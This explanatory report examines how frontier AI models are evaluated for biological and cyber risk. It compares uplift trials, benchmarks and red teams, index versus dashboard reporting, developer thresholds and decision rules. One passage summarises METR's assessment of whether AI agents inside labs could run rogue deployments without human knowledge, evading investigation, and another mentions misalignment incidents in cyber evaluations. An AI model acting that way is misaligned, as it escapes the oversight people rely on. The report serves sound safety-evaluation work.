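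These figures are rough because the trial results are not really percentages of correct answers, but a disagreement of nearly five units is far too large to treat as ordinary link error. An average of the two gaps would not describe either model. The evaluator would do better to start a new series for the practical test, keep reporting the knowledge score beside it, and derive a new threshold from the harm in question instead of converting the old one.

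## When benchmarks, uplift trials and red teams disagree

Knowledge tests and practical tests sometimes suggest opposite conclusions about risk. In biology, AI models outscore experts on several tests of knowledge and design, yet in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who used AI were no more likely to finish the work than those who did not.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally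 block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

The researchers set five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. After the pipetting task, participants could choose what to attempt next, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus, so many never reached that task. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no protocols or teaching, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

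The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

On single tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

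After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the three-task sequence itself, the pooled estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The pooled estimate is above 1 because the model also used data from the other tasks, where AI users did better. Pooling is reasonable when data are sparse, but it means that the direction of the effect depends on the method of analysis.

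### The evidence on the other side

Benchmarks suggest a much larger effect. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions, often with photographs, about how to fix problems in complex virology experiments, written so that people could not answer them by searching the internet. By 2025 the best model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI agents (models that can use software tools) on three tasks: designing DNA fragments, disguising them from DNA suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median human expert on every task. The experts had doctorates or equivalent experience and up to five hours per task, but only 9 to 13 attempted each one, and their average scores were between 0.20 and 0.33. An expert's typical failure could be a programming mistake, so the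 comparison partly measures coding skill.

Liu and colleagues also left refusals out of the scores. Three of the newest models refused every attempt at the screening task. A model that refused nine of ten attempts and succeeded on the tenth would score 1.0 under this rule, but 0.1 if refusals counted as failures. Leaving refusals out is better for measuring capability, because an attacker may get past them, but a score from a single answered attempt is very uncertain.

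Trials done entirely on a computer also show large gains. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.277, novices without AI scored 0.051, and experts without AI scored 0.222. The exception was a long virology design problem, on which novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper.

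Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the wording. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. The difference matters when comparing this result with the laboratory estimate of 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates. If accuracy without AI is held at 5%, the interval for the accuracy ratio in the computer-based trial runs from about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory interval, whose upper end is 2.62.

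Developers' own trials have also had mixed results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. For two Claude models, the groups with AI scored 2.53 and 1.70 times as high as the group without it.

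Amazon's trial was far larger. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, collected attack plans from 527 teams of non-experts in four fields, including 139 teams in biology. Some teams wrote plans with an unreleased Amazon model, some with only the internet, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were written with the model's help.

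Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing ones. They found no material uplift in biology. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of the biology plans, above Amazon's 10% threshold for concern. The two findings are compatible, since people with a search engine may also produce a good plan. An index that averaged the two criteria would put biology halfway between safe and dangerous.

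Red teams tend to give intermediate answers. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, judging that it saved a specialist meaningful time but did not reliably produce new insights. Biologists who wrote virology protocols with its help still made an average of 4.3 critical errors. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that no participant in a second trial produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credible to carry out.

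### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Who did the work | Compared with | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AI agents alone | Experts without AI | Computer-checked designs and code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices using AI | Novices with the internet | Correct answers |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts using AI | Non-experts with the internet | Experts' grades for written plans |
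| Hong and colleagues | Novices using AI | Novices with the internet | Laboratory samples that passed a test |

Some of a model's ability is lost when a novice uses it. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 0.605 and novices using models scored 0.422. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 0.492 and 0.253. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices relied too little on models that were better than they were. More is lost when the novice has to do physical work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video, unlike text, shows how to handle cells.

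Manual skill is only part of the explanation, though. AI users gained the most in cell culture, which the planners of the laboratory trial had expected to be hard because it depends on unwritten know-how. AI users did no better than other participants at assembling DNA, where the models often failed at the computer-based part of the job by suggesting wrong sequences and reagents. Laboratory work also doesn't always need a skilled human. When Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the code for a real laboratory robot, with a person passing error messages back to the model, all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly.

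The age of the models cannot explain why novices gained far more in the computer-based trial than in the laboratory trial, because both trials used models of the same generation. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in its last weeks. Age is a better reason to doubt that the laboratory result still holds in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on designing DNA fragments, a skill close to the one the laboratory trial's participants struggled with.

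Participants may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (chunks of text). Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the interval for that comparison was wide (an odds ratio of 1.39, from 0.71 to 2.73), so practice might still help. Clumsy use is not an error if the trial is meant to show what an untrained person would do with a chatbot. But the trial underestimates the danger if the concern is what a patient attacker could learn to do.

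Benchmarks can also underestimate a model. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's biological and chemical tests, estimates that Anthropic gave human participants 2 to 10 times the resources it gave the model in an RNA sequence design task. It also notes that Anthropic's conclusion rested on possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. With three raters, replacing one can move the median by a full point.

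The most important cause is probably the small number of successes in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A null result would therefore occur about 64% of the time even if AI doubled the odds, compared with about 95% if it had no effect. The Bayes factor favoring no effect is only about 1.5 when compared with a doubling and about 3.5 when compared with a tripling.

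The result of an uplift trial also depends on its comparison group. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its result as not statistically significant. A trial like this measures what a release would add to the models people already have, so it could show no uplift for a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already on the market. A trial against the internet alone would show a large effect for both.

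*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of uplift trials and red-team exercises depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. It adds that people commonly rely on these results without knowing where the assumptions behind them fail. Anthropic's biologists, Amazon's students with one college course and the laboratory novices represent different attackers, and a model could help one group a great deal and another hardly at all.

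The direction of the disagreement also matters. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a poor score on biology benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". Small trials are roughly the opposite, since a clear gain is informative and a null result is not. High benchmark scores with a null trial, the pattern in biology and in model A, are therefore the least informative combination, and both results can easily be right. Low benchmark scores and a large gain in a trial would contradict each other, and an evaluator should suspect a fault in one of the tests.

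### Do tests with the same label agree?

Disagreement also occurs outside biology. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety properties such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. All were single-turn question-and-answer tests that a computer could score, so the set included no uplift trials or red-team exercises. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept their designers claimed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike.

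The researchers had to drop eight benchmarks before comparing anything. Four were saturated, with the top model scoring barely higher than the median one. The other four ranked models differently from an established public set of results, apparently because the two teams had worded their instructions differently. The average correlation with the public results was only 0.25 on these four, compared with 0.74 on the ten other benchmarks that both teams had run.

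Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed. A reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark, so the separate labels added little. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly. Some pairs of benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for the detection of unsafe content ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. The pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024.

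Agreement between benchmarks often depended more on how they were scored than on what they were meant to measure. Desai and colleagues predicted the agreement between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format, and the effect of format was twice as large (0.275 compared with 0.138). Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge formed a distinct group. When the analysis distinguished only between AI judges and all other formats, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. If the same AI judge scores three biology tests, their agreement may therefore be due as much to the judge as to the biology capability being tested.

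Some benchmarks also appear to measure something other than what they are meant to. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John both go to the gym. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests.

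Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to check newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which need not go together because each is a separate part of the baby's condition. Averaging two thermometers is different because both measure the same temperature, so if they differ by ten degrees, one of them is broken.

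An evaluator has to decide whether two tests measure the same thing before interpreting a disagreement between them. Model A's knowledge and protocol benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, so a large gap between them would suggest a problem with the tests. Its knowledge and its practical help to novices are related but different, so a gap between those is information about the model, and the index should preserve it.

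### How an average hides the conflict

With four equally weighted components, model A has an index of 0.60 and model B has 0.55. The index leaves out the spread of the components, which range from 0.10 to 0.95 for A and from 0.50 to 0.60 for B. A model that scored 0.60 on every test would have the same index as A, but its evaluators would have no disagreement to explain.

Recomputing the index with one component left out each time is a simple way to bring this out.

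| Component left out | Model A | Model B | Looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Knowledge benchmark | 0.48 | 0.53 | B |
| Laboratory-protocol benchmark | 0.50 | 0.53 | B |
| Uplift trial | 0.77 | 0.57 | A |
| Red-team rating | 0.65 | 0.57 | A |

Depending on which test the evaluator skips, A's index ranges from 0.48 to 0.77 and B's from 0.53 to 0.57. At the threshold of 0.58 used earlier, the choice of test can change only A's result.

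When two tests measure the same thing, leaving out one at a time understates how much the index depends on them, because the other still contributes the same information. It is better to leave out a whole kind of evidence at once. With both benchmarks removed, A's index falls to 0.28 and B's to 0.50. Neither method can detect an error that all the components share, such as under-elicitation.

Publishing the lowest and highest components beside the index is easy and would distinguish A from B. However, the spread depends on the choice of scale. On the scale used so far, a gain of 40 percentage points in the uplift trial counts as 1.0. If a gain of 20 points counted as 1.0, B's trial result would be 1.00 instead of 0.50. B's components would then range from 0.50 to 1.00, and its tests would no longer appear to agree.

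### Simulating the disputed choices

Leave-one-out results vary only the list of tests. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques as Tools for the Quality Assessment of Composite Indicators*, set out a way of varying all the disputed choices together. They applied it to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which ranked countries. For an index of dangerous capability, the procedure would be:

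1. List the choices that a reasonable critic might have made differently, such as the weights, the scale for each test and the formula.
2. Give each choice a set of options or a range.
3. Pick one option for every choice at random and compute the index. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range of results, and how often each model comes out ahead.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from each choice alone and how much from choices in combination.

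Suppose first that only the weights are in dispute, and that every way of dividing the total weight among the four components is equally likely. A's index then falls between 0.33 and 0.84 in 90% of cases, and B's between 0.51 and 0.59. A is ahead 65% of the time. If the scale for the trial is also in dispute, and the gain that counts as 1.0 could be anything from 20 to 40 points, A is ahead 57% of the time.

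The fifth step shows which choices are most worth debating. In this example, the weights alone account for about 95% of the variation in the gap between A and B, and the trial's scale for about 3%. The scale can still reverse the ranking by itself. With four equal weights, B overtakes A if a gain of less than about 27 points counts as 1.0.

Simulation still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the ranges. If the evaluator draws random weights for the three kinds of evidence (benchmarks, trial and red team) instead of the four components, A scores higher in only 39% of draws. Both simulations treat all weights as equally likely, yet they favour different models. The 65% figure is therefore the share of formulas in one set that give A the higher score, not the probability that A is more dangerous. A developer that preferred a particular answer could choose a set of formulas that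 favours it.

A wide range is still useful because it shows that the ranking here depends on whether knowledge or practical help counts for more. The evaluator can state this openly and look for evidence on which should count for more. If A came out ahead in 99% of cases however the evaluator drew the weights, nobody would need to argue about them.

### A rule that flags conflict

An evaluator can also decide in advance how much disagreement is too much. Gupta and colleagues did this for their graders. If two experts differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert rated the plan too. The final score was the average of all the ratings, so the extra rating did not override the others. Ratings of 2, 8 and 8 would give a 6, which no expert chose.

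The same idea applied to components would flag any model whose results differ by 0.30 or more, so it would flag A (0.85) and pass B (0.10). Some flags would be false alarms, because a trial with 80 people per group has a standard error of about 0.17 on this scale, and its result would land 0.30 or more from the true value about 8% of the time by chance. A's gap is much too large to be explained by chance. But the rule assumes that a score of 0.50 on a quiz should correspond to 0.50 in a trial, and nobody has shown that it does.

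Comparing conclusions avoids this assumption. For each test, the evaluator sets a threshold on the test's own scale and records whether the result is above it, below it or too uncertain to tell. Suppose the threshold for the trial is a gain of 10 points. A's 95% interval runs from about −9 to 17 points and B's from about 6 to 34. Both include 10, so both results are too uncertain to tell. Under this rule, A's results do not conflict, because its benchmark scores are high and its trial is inconclusive. The evaluator would then know that A needs a larger trial, whereas the rule based on the size of the gap would only have identified a disagreement.

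The weakness of this approach is that "too uncertain to tell" will be a common entry. Trials small enough for developers to afford often cannot distinguish a 10-point gain from none, and a rule that always requires more evidence soon stops influencing decisions. Evaluators can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand how to count an unresolved result if no larger trial takes place.

### One number or a dashboard

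These remedies all add figures alongside the index, which raises the question of whether to have an index at all. The alternative is a dashboard, a small set of indicators that are not combined into one score. Statisticians who measure the progress of countries have argued for years about which is better, though both sides mostly agree on the technical facts.

The OECD handbook lists arguments for and against composite indicators. The arguments for them are that they summarise complicated matters for decision-makers, are easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, show progress over time, and help the public hold governments to account. The arguments against are that a badly built index can mislead and invite simplistic conclusions, that an index can hide a serious failing in one dimension, and that people can misuse it to support a policy they already wanted.

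The best-known case for the dashboard is in the *Report by the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress* (2009), by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The French government had set up the commission to look beyond economic output. The report compares the problem to driving a car, which shows its speed and remaining fuel on separate dials. A single meter that added the two together would be useless, because the driver needs to know which one calls for action.

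If model A has a high index because it contains a lot of biology knowledge, the developer might train it not to reveal that knowledge. If the index is high because novices succeed with the model's help, the developer may need to restrict who can use it. The developer cannot tell from an index of 0.60 which response is needed.

The economist Martin Ravallion (2010) made a different objection in *Mashup Indices of Development*. He used "mashup" for an index whose makers choose the components and weights freely, with little guidance from theory or established practice. Economic output also combines unlike things, such as cars and haircuts, but it weights them by market prices. A mashup has no comparable source of weights, and Ravallion wanted its makers to state the trade-offs their formulas imply.

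A's index would probably not hold up well against Ravallion's objection. With equal weights, a rise of 10 percentage points on the knowledge benchmark raises the index as much as a rise of 4 percentage points in the share of novices who succeed. Few biologists would defend that trade-off if asked directly, but the equal weights keep the question from coming up. The objection is weaker against a risk model, where probabilities and estimated damages serve as weights, much as prices do in measures of economic output. Experts may estimate these quantities wrongly, but the quantities have correct values.

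Defenders of a single number reply that people who read a dashboard also weigh its figures but don't write the weights down. With a published formula, a critic can change one weight and show the effect on the result, as the simulations above do. A formula also scores each year's models the same way, which a committee may not do.

Large dashboards also tend to lose their readers. Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi acknowledged that large, varied sets of indicators lack the appeal of a single headline figure, which helped make economic output so influential. They also asked statistical offices to publish the data people would need to build their own summary indices. The Apgar score is a good example of what supporters of a single score have in mind. It has been in use since the 1950s partly because a nurse can compute it in seconds, and doctors still see the five signs separately when they decide on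 treatment.

Averaging two benchmarks of laboratory knowledge loses little, because both measure the same thing. Adding an uplift trial to that average hides the difference between what a model knows and how much it helps people, which is the distinction that matters most in biology at present. An evaluator could therefore combine results within each kind of evidence and report the kinds side by side. Model A would have 0.93 for knowledge, 0.10 for measured uplift and 0.45 for the red team's judgement, and model B would have 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50. Readers can understand three figures without a formula, but each should include its margin of error, because A's 0.10 is the least certain of its three figures and the most likely to reassure.

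## From an indicator to a decision

Whether an evaluator reports one figure or three, someone still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. The large AI developers mostly make this decision without a combined index of danger. They describe thresholds in words, run many tests, and have executives or a committee judge whether the results show that the model has crossed one.

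### Thresholds in words

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the comparison year is fixed, OpenAI cannot judge a model harmless just because a rival has released an equally dangerous one.

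Google DeepMind starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Microsoft rates capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young.

These definitions don't specify what score on a virology benchmark would count as meaningful help. Someone has to decide that, as two verdicts from 2026 show.

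### A biology verdict

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. The assessment had four parts:

1. People worked with the model in red-team exercises, and experts judged the quality of its strategy, ideas and technical advice.
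2. The company ran automated tests for each threshold. Those for CB-2 included an RNA design task and a task about predicting which altered virus shells would still package genetic material.
3. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty".
4. It released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

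The automated tests produced scores, but the experts' assessments were judgements, and so was the step from all the results to a verdict. According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the CB-2 verdict depends mostly on the model's shortcomings in the exercises with people. The reviewers agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they object that no outside group checked the claim, although Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to test for risks from autonomous behaviour.

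In the same assessment, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. The use of simulated people is the stronger reason, since real people may be harder to manipulate. Saturation is a poor reason for reassurance, because a saturated score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

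The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy also puts less emphasis on pass/fail thresholds in general and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* of an unofficial summary of the company's Mythos Preview system card. This lets the company use evidence that no test captures. In September it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cyber evaluations, and a weighted index of test scores would have missed these incidents.

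Sometimes the verdict is based on a comparison with an earlier model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it argued that the model showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This kind of comparison carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment.

### A cyber verdict

OpenAI took only days to assess its GPT-6 Astra model. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) states that internal evaluations over the previous few days had indicated significant advances in hacking and in coding without supervision. From these results and experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

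The evaluations could be scored, but experts had to judge whether the results met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which is a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector".

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed doubt but ended up on different sides of their thresholds. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, since the evidence on Astra may have been more alarming. But the burden of proof can decide a borderline case. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that acts unless the chance is below 5% would add safeguards, and one that acts only above 50% would not, even if both accepted all the test results.

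### Numerical thresholds in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the same twelve developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for setting quantitative thresholds on key risk indicators. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. How much weight a null result deserves depends heavily on that figure, as the earlier 160-person example showed.

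OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up its own development. A model would reach it if a generation of progress took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

No developer stated its risk tolerance as both a severity and a probability. For misuse, xAI gave a severity of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said what probability it would accept. No developer scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within its tolerance. Without these figures, an outsider cannot check whether a threshold is set at the right level, however carefully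 the developer combines its test results.

The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These totals are themselves composite indicators, computed with weights the researchers chose. Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, they got 5% and 20% respectively. Stelling and colleagues explain that they rewarded explicit written commitments, whereas other scorecards also count safety research and published test results.

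The assessment has two main limits. It covers what developers promise in their frameworks, so a developer with good unpublished practices would score badly and one that broke its promises could score well. It also covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

### Yellow lines and red lines

A graded system lets a developer respond before a model becomes intolerably dangerous. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as threat scenarios that could lead to them. The lines divide models into three zones:

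- In the green zone, the developer can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger protections and must control access to the model.
- In the red zone, it must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

In July 2025 the lab assessed 18 models and found none in the red zone. None had crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most had crossed it for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone. The lab gives each model a separate zone for each area of risk, so a yellow result for persuasion is not averaged with a green one for hacking.

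Shanghai AI Lab does compute a composite, but to compare models' capabilities. It applies min-max scaling to every benchmark, then gives half the weight to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks for the risk in question. The rescaling has odd effects. Scores on one coding benchmark ran from 72.0 to 98.2, and scores on a mathematics competition from 6.7 to 86.7. After rescaling, ten extra points on the coding benchmark count about three times as much as ten on the competition, mainly because even the weakest model could do most of the coding tasks.

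The tests need updating as models improve, or the yellow line will stop being a useful warning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, enlarged the lab's test of autonomous cyber attacks to 32 environments, with 17 new complex scenarios. A model that was green on the smaller set might not be green on the larger one.

### A verdict without an index

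METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) reached a more detailed verdict without using an index. It assessed whether, in February and March 2026, AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI.

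METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. For means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, information from the companies, and public evidence about how AI performed in real work. METR also considered notable absences of evidence. It put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendency to misbehave or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

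METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. For example, they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation. This reasoning has the same structure as the loss-of-control score that multiplies motive, capability and evasion, since a rogue deployment needs all three. But METR distinguished small deployments from robust ones, and a product of three averages cannot make that distinction. METR also discounted the kind of test that much of that score depends on.

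The disadvantage is that nobody can rerun a written judgement with different weights, or compare "plausibly" with a tolerance of 1% a year. METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Unless it applies the same standard of plausibility, readers will not know how much of any change in its conclusion is due to the models.

### Five decision rules and their errors

The simplest way to make a verdict repeatable is to set a threshold for each test and a rule for combining the outcomes. The rule can require action if any test exceeds its threshold, if all do, or if a set number do. It can also apply one threshold to a composite score, or leave the decision to a panel.

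Suppose an evaluator runs five independent tests, each for a different skill. Each test gives a false alarm on 10% of safe models and detects 70% of the models that are dangerous in its skill. The chance that a safe model gets no false alarms is 0.9⁵ = 59%, so the "any" rule flags 41% of safe models. The "all" rule flags a safe model only if all five tests give false alarms, which has a probability of 0.1⁵ = 0.001%.

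| Rule | False alarms on safe models | Missed models, dangerous in all five skills | Missed models, dangerous in one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test over its threshold | 41% | 0.2% | 20% |
| At least two over | 8% | 3% | 74% |
| At least three over | 0.9% | 16% | 96% |
| All five over | 0.001% | 83% | 99.99% |
| Average over a threshold | 8% | 0.4% | 72% |

The last row assumes that test errors follow a bell curve, with the threshold set to give as many false alarms as the "at least two" rule. The average misses fewer of the models that are dangerous all round, because it uses how far each result lies from its threshold, not just whether it crosses. It misses 72% of the models that are dangerous in a single skill, because four ordinary results dilute the alarming one.

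The best rule therefore depends on how many skills the danger shows in. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous and missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If danger shows in all five skills, the expected loss per model, counted in false alarms, is about 0.10 under the average rule and 0.40 under the "any" rule. If danger shows in only one skill, the loss is about 3.7 under the average rule and 1.4 under the "any" rule. An evaluator who is testing alternative routes to a harm should lean towards "any" because one route is enough to cause the harm, which is also why the maximum suits such tests.

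An evaluator can reduce the false alarms of the "any" rule by making each threshold stricter. To bring the overall false alarm rate down to 10%, each of the five tests must have a rate of at most 2.1%. But each test then catches only 41% of the models that are dangerous in the skill it measures, down from 70%.

### Why correlated tests fall in between

The false alarm rates of 41% and 0.001% hold only if the tests err independently. If the five tests were copies of each other, they would always agree, so the "any" and "all" rules would both give 10% false alarms and 30% missed dangers.

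Real tests usually fall between these extremes because they share some causes of error, such as an AI judge or a failure to draw out a model's full ability. Their false alarms therefore tend to occur together, so fewer safe models set off at least one alarm, and more set off all five, than if their errors were independent. If the test errors have a correlation of 0.5, the "any" rule gives false alarms on 29% of safe models and the "all" rule on 0.6%.

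The errors on dangerous models also cluster. With the same correlation, the "any" rule misses 5.5% of the models that are dangerous in all five skills, more than 20 times as many as with independent tests. The "all" rule misses 63% of them, compared with 83% for independent tests. Adding a sixth test of the same kind would help the "any" rule much less than it would if the tests were independent.

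### The "any" rule as a first filter

METR has drafted an "any" rule for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer has to run more intensive evaluations if its model reaches the threshold on any benchmark in a list covering biology, hacking and AI research. The template sets the thresholds well below the scores of human experts, who got 79% on one test of laboratory protocols.

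An "any" rule makes sense here because a false alarm leads only to another round of testing. In the five-test example, 41% of safe models would go on to the second round. If that round wrongly flagged 10% of safe models and missed 10% of dangerous ones, the two rounds together would wrongly flag about 4% of safe models and miss about 10% of models that are dangerous in all five skills.

### Panels and vetoes

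A panel can use evidence that no rule anticipated, but the same arithmetic applies to its members' votes. The panel follows an "any" rule if a single member can block a release, and an "all" rule if blocking takes a unanimous vote. The members also read the same test results, so their errors are correlated.

A review panel that can dismiss alarms can undo the benefit of a cautious rule. Suppose the panel reviews every alarm from the "any" rule and dismisses 80% of the false ones and 20% of the real ones. False alarms fall from 41% to 8%, but the rule and panel together miss 20% of the models that are dangerous in all five skills, up from 0.2% for the rule alone. A panel that can only add alarms cannot increase the number of dangerous models missed. A sensible compromise would let the panel dismiss an alarm only if it publishes its reasons.

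Companies differ in who makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of board-level risk oversight at only a few companies.

The choice of rule also changes the outcome for models A and B. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for both benchmarks, 0.25 for the uplift trial (a gain of 10 percentage points) and 0.60 for the red-team rating. A exceeds the thresholds on both benchmarks, while B exceeds only the one for the trial.

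| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any test over its threshold | Flagged | Flagged |
| At least two over | Flagged | Not flagged |
| All four over | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Equal-weight index over 0.58 | Flagged | Not flagged |

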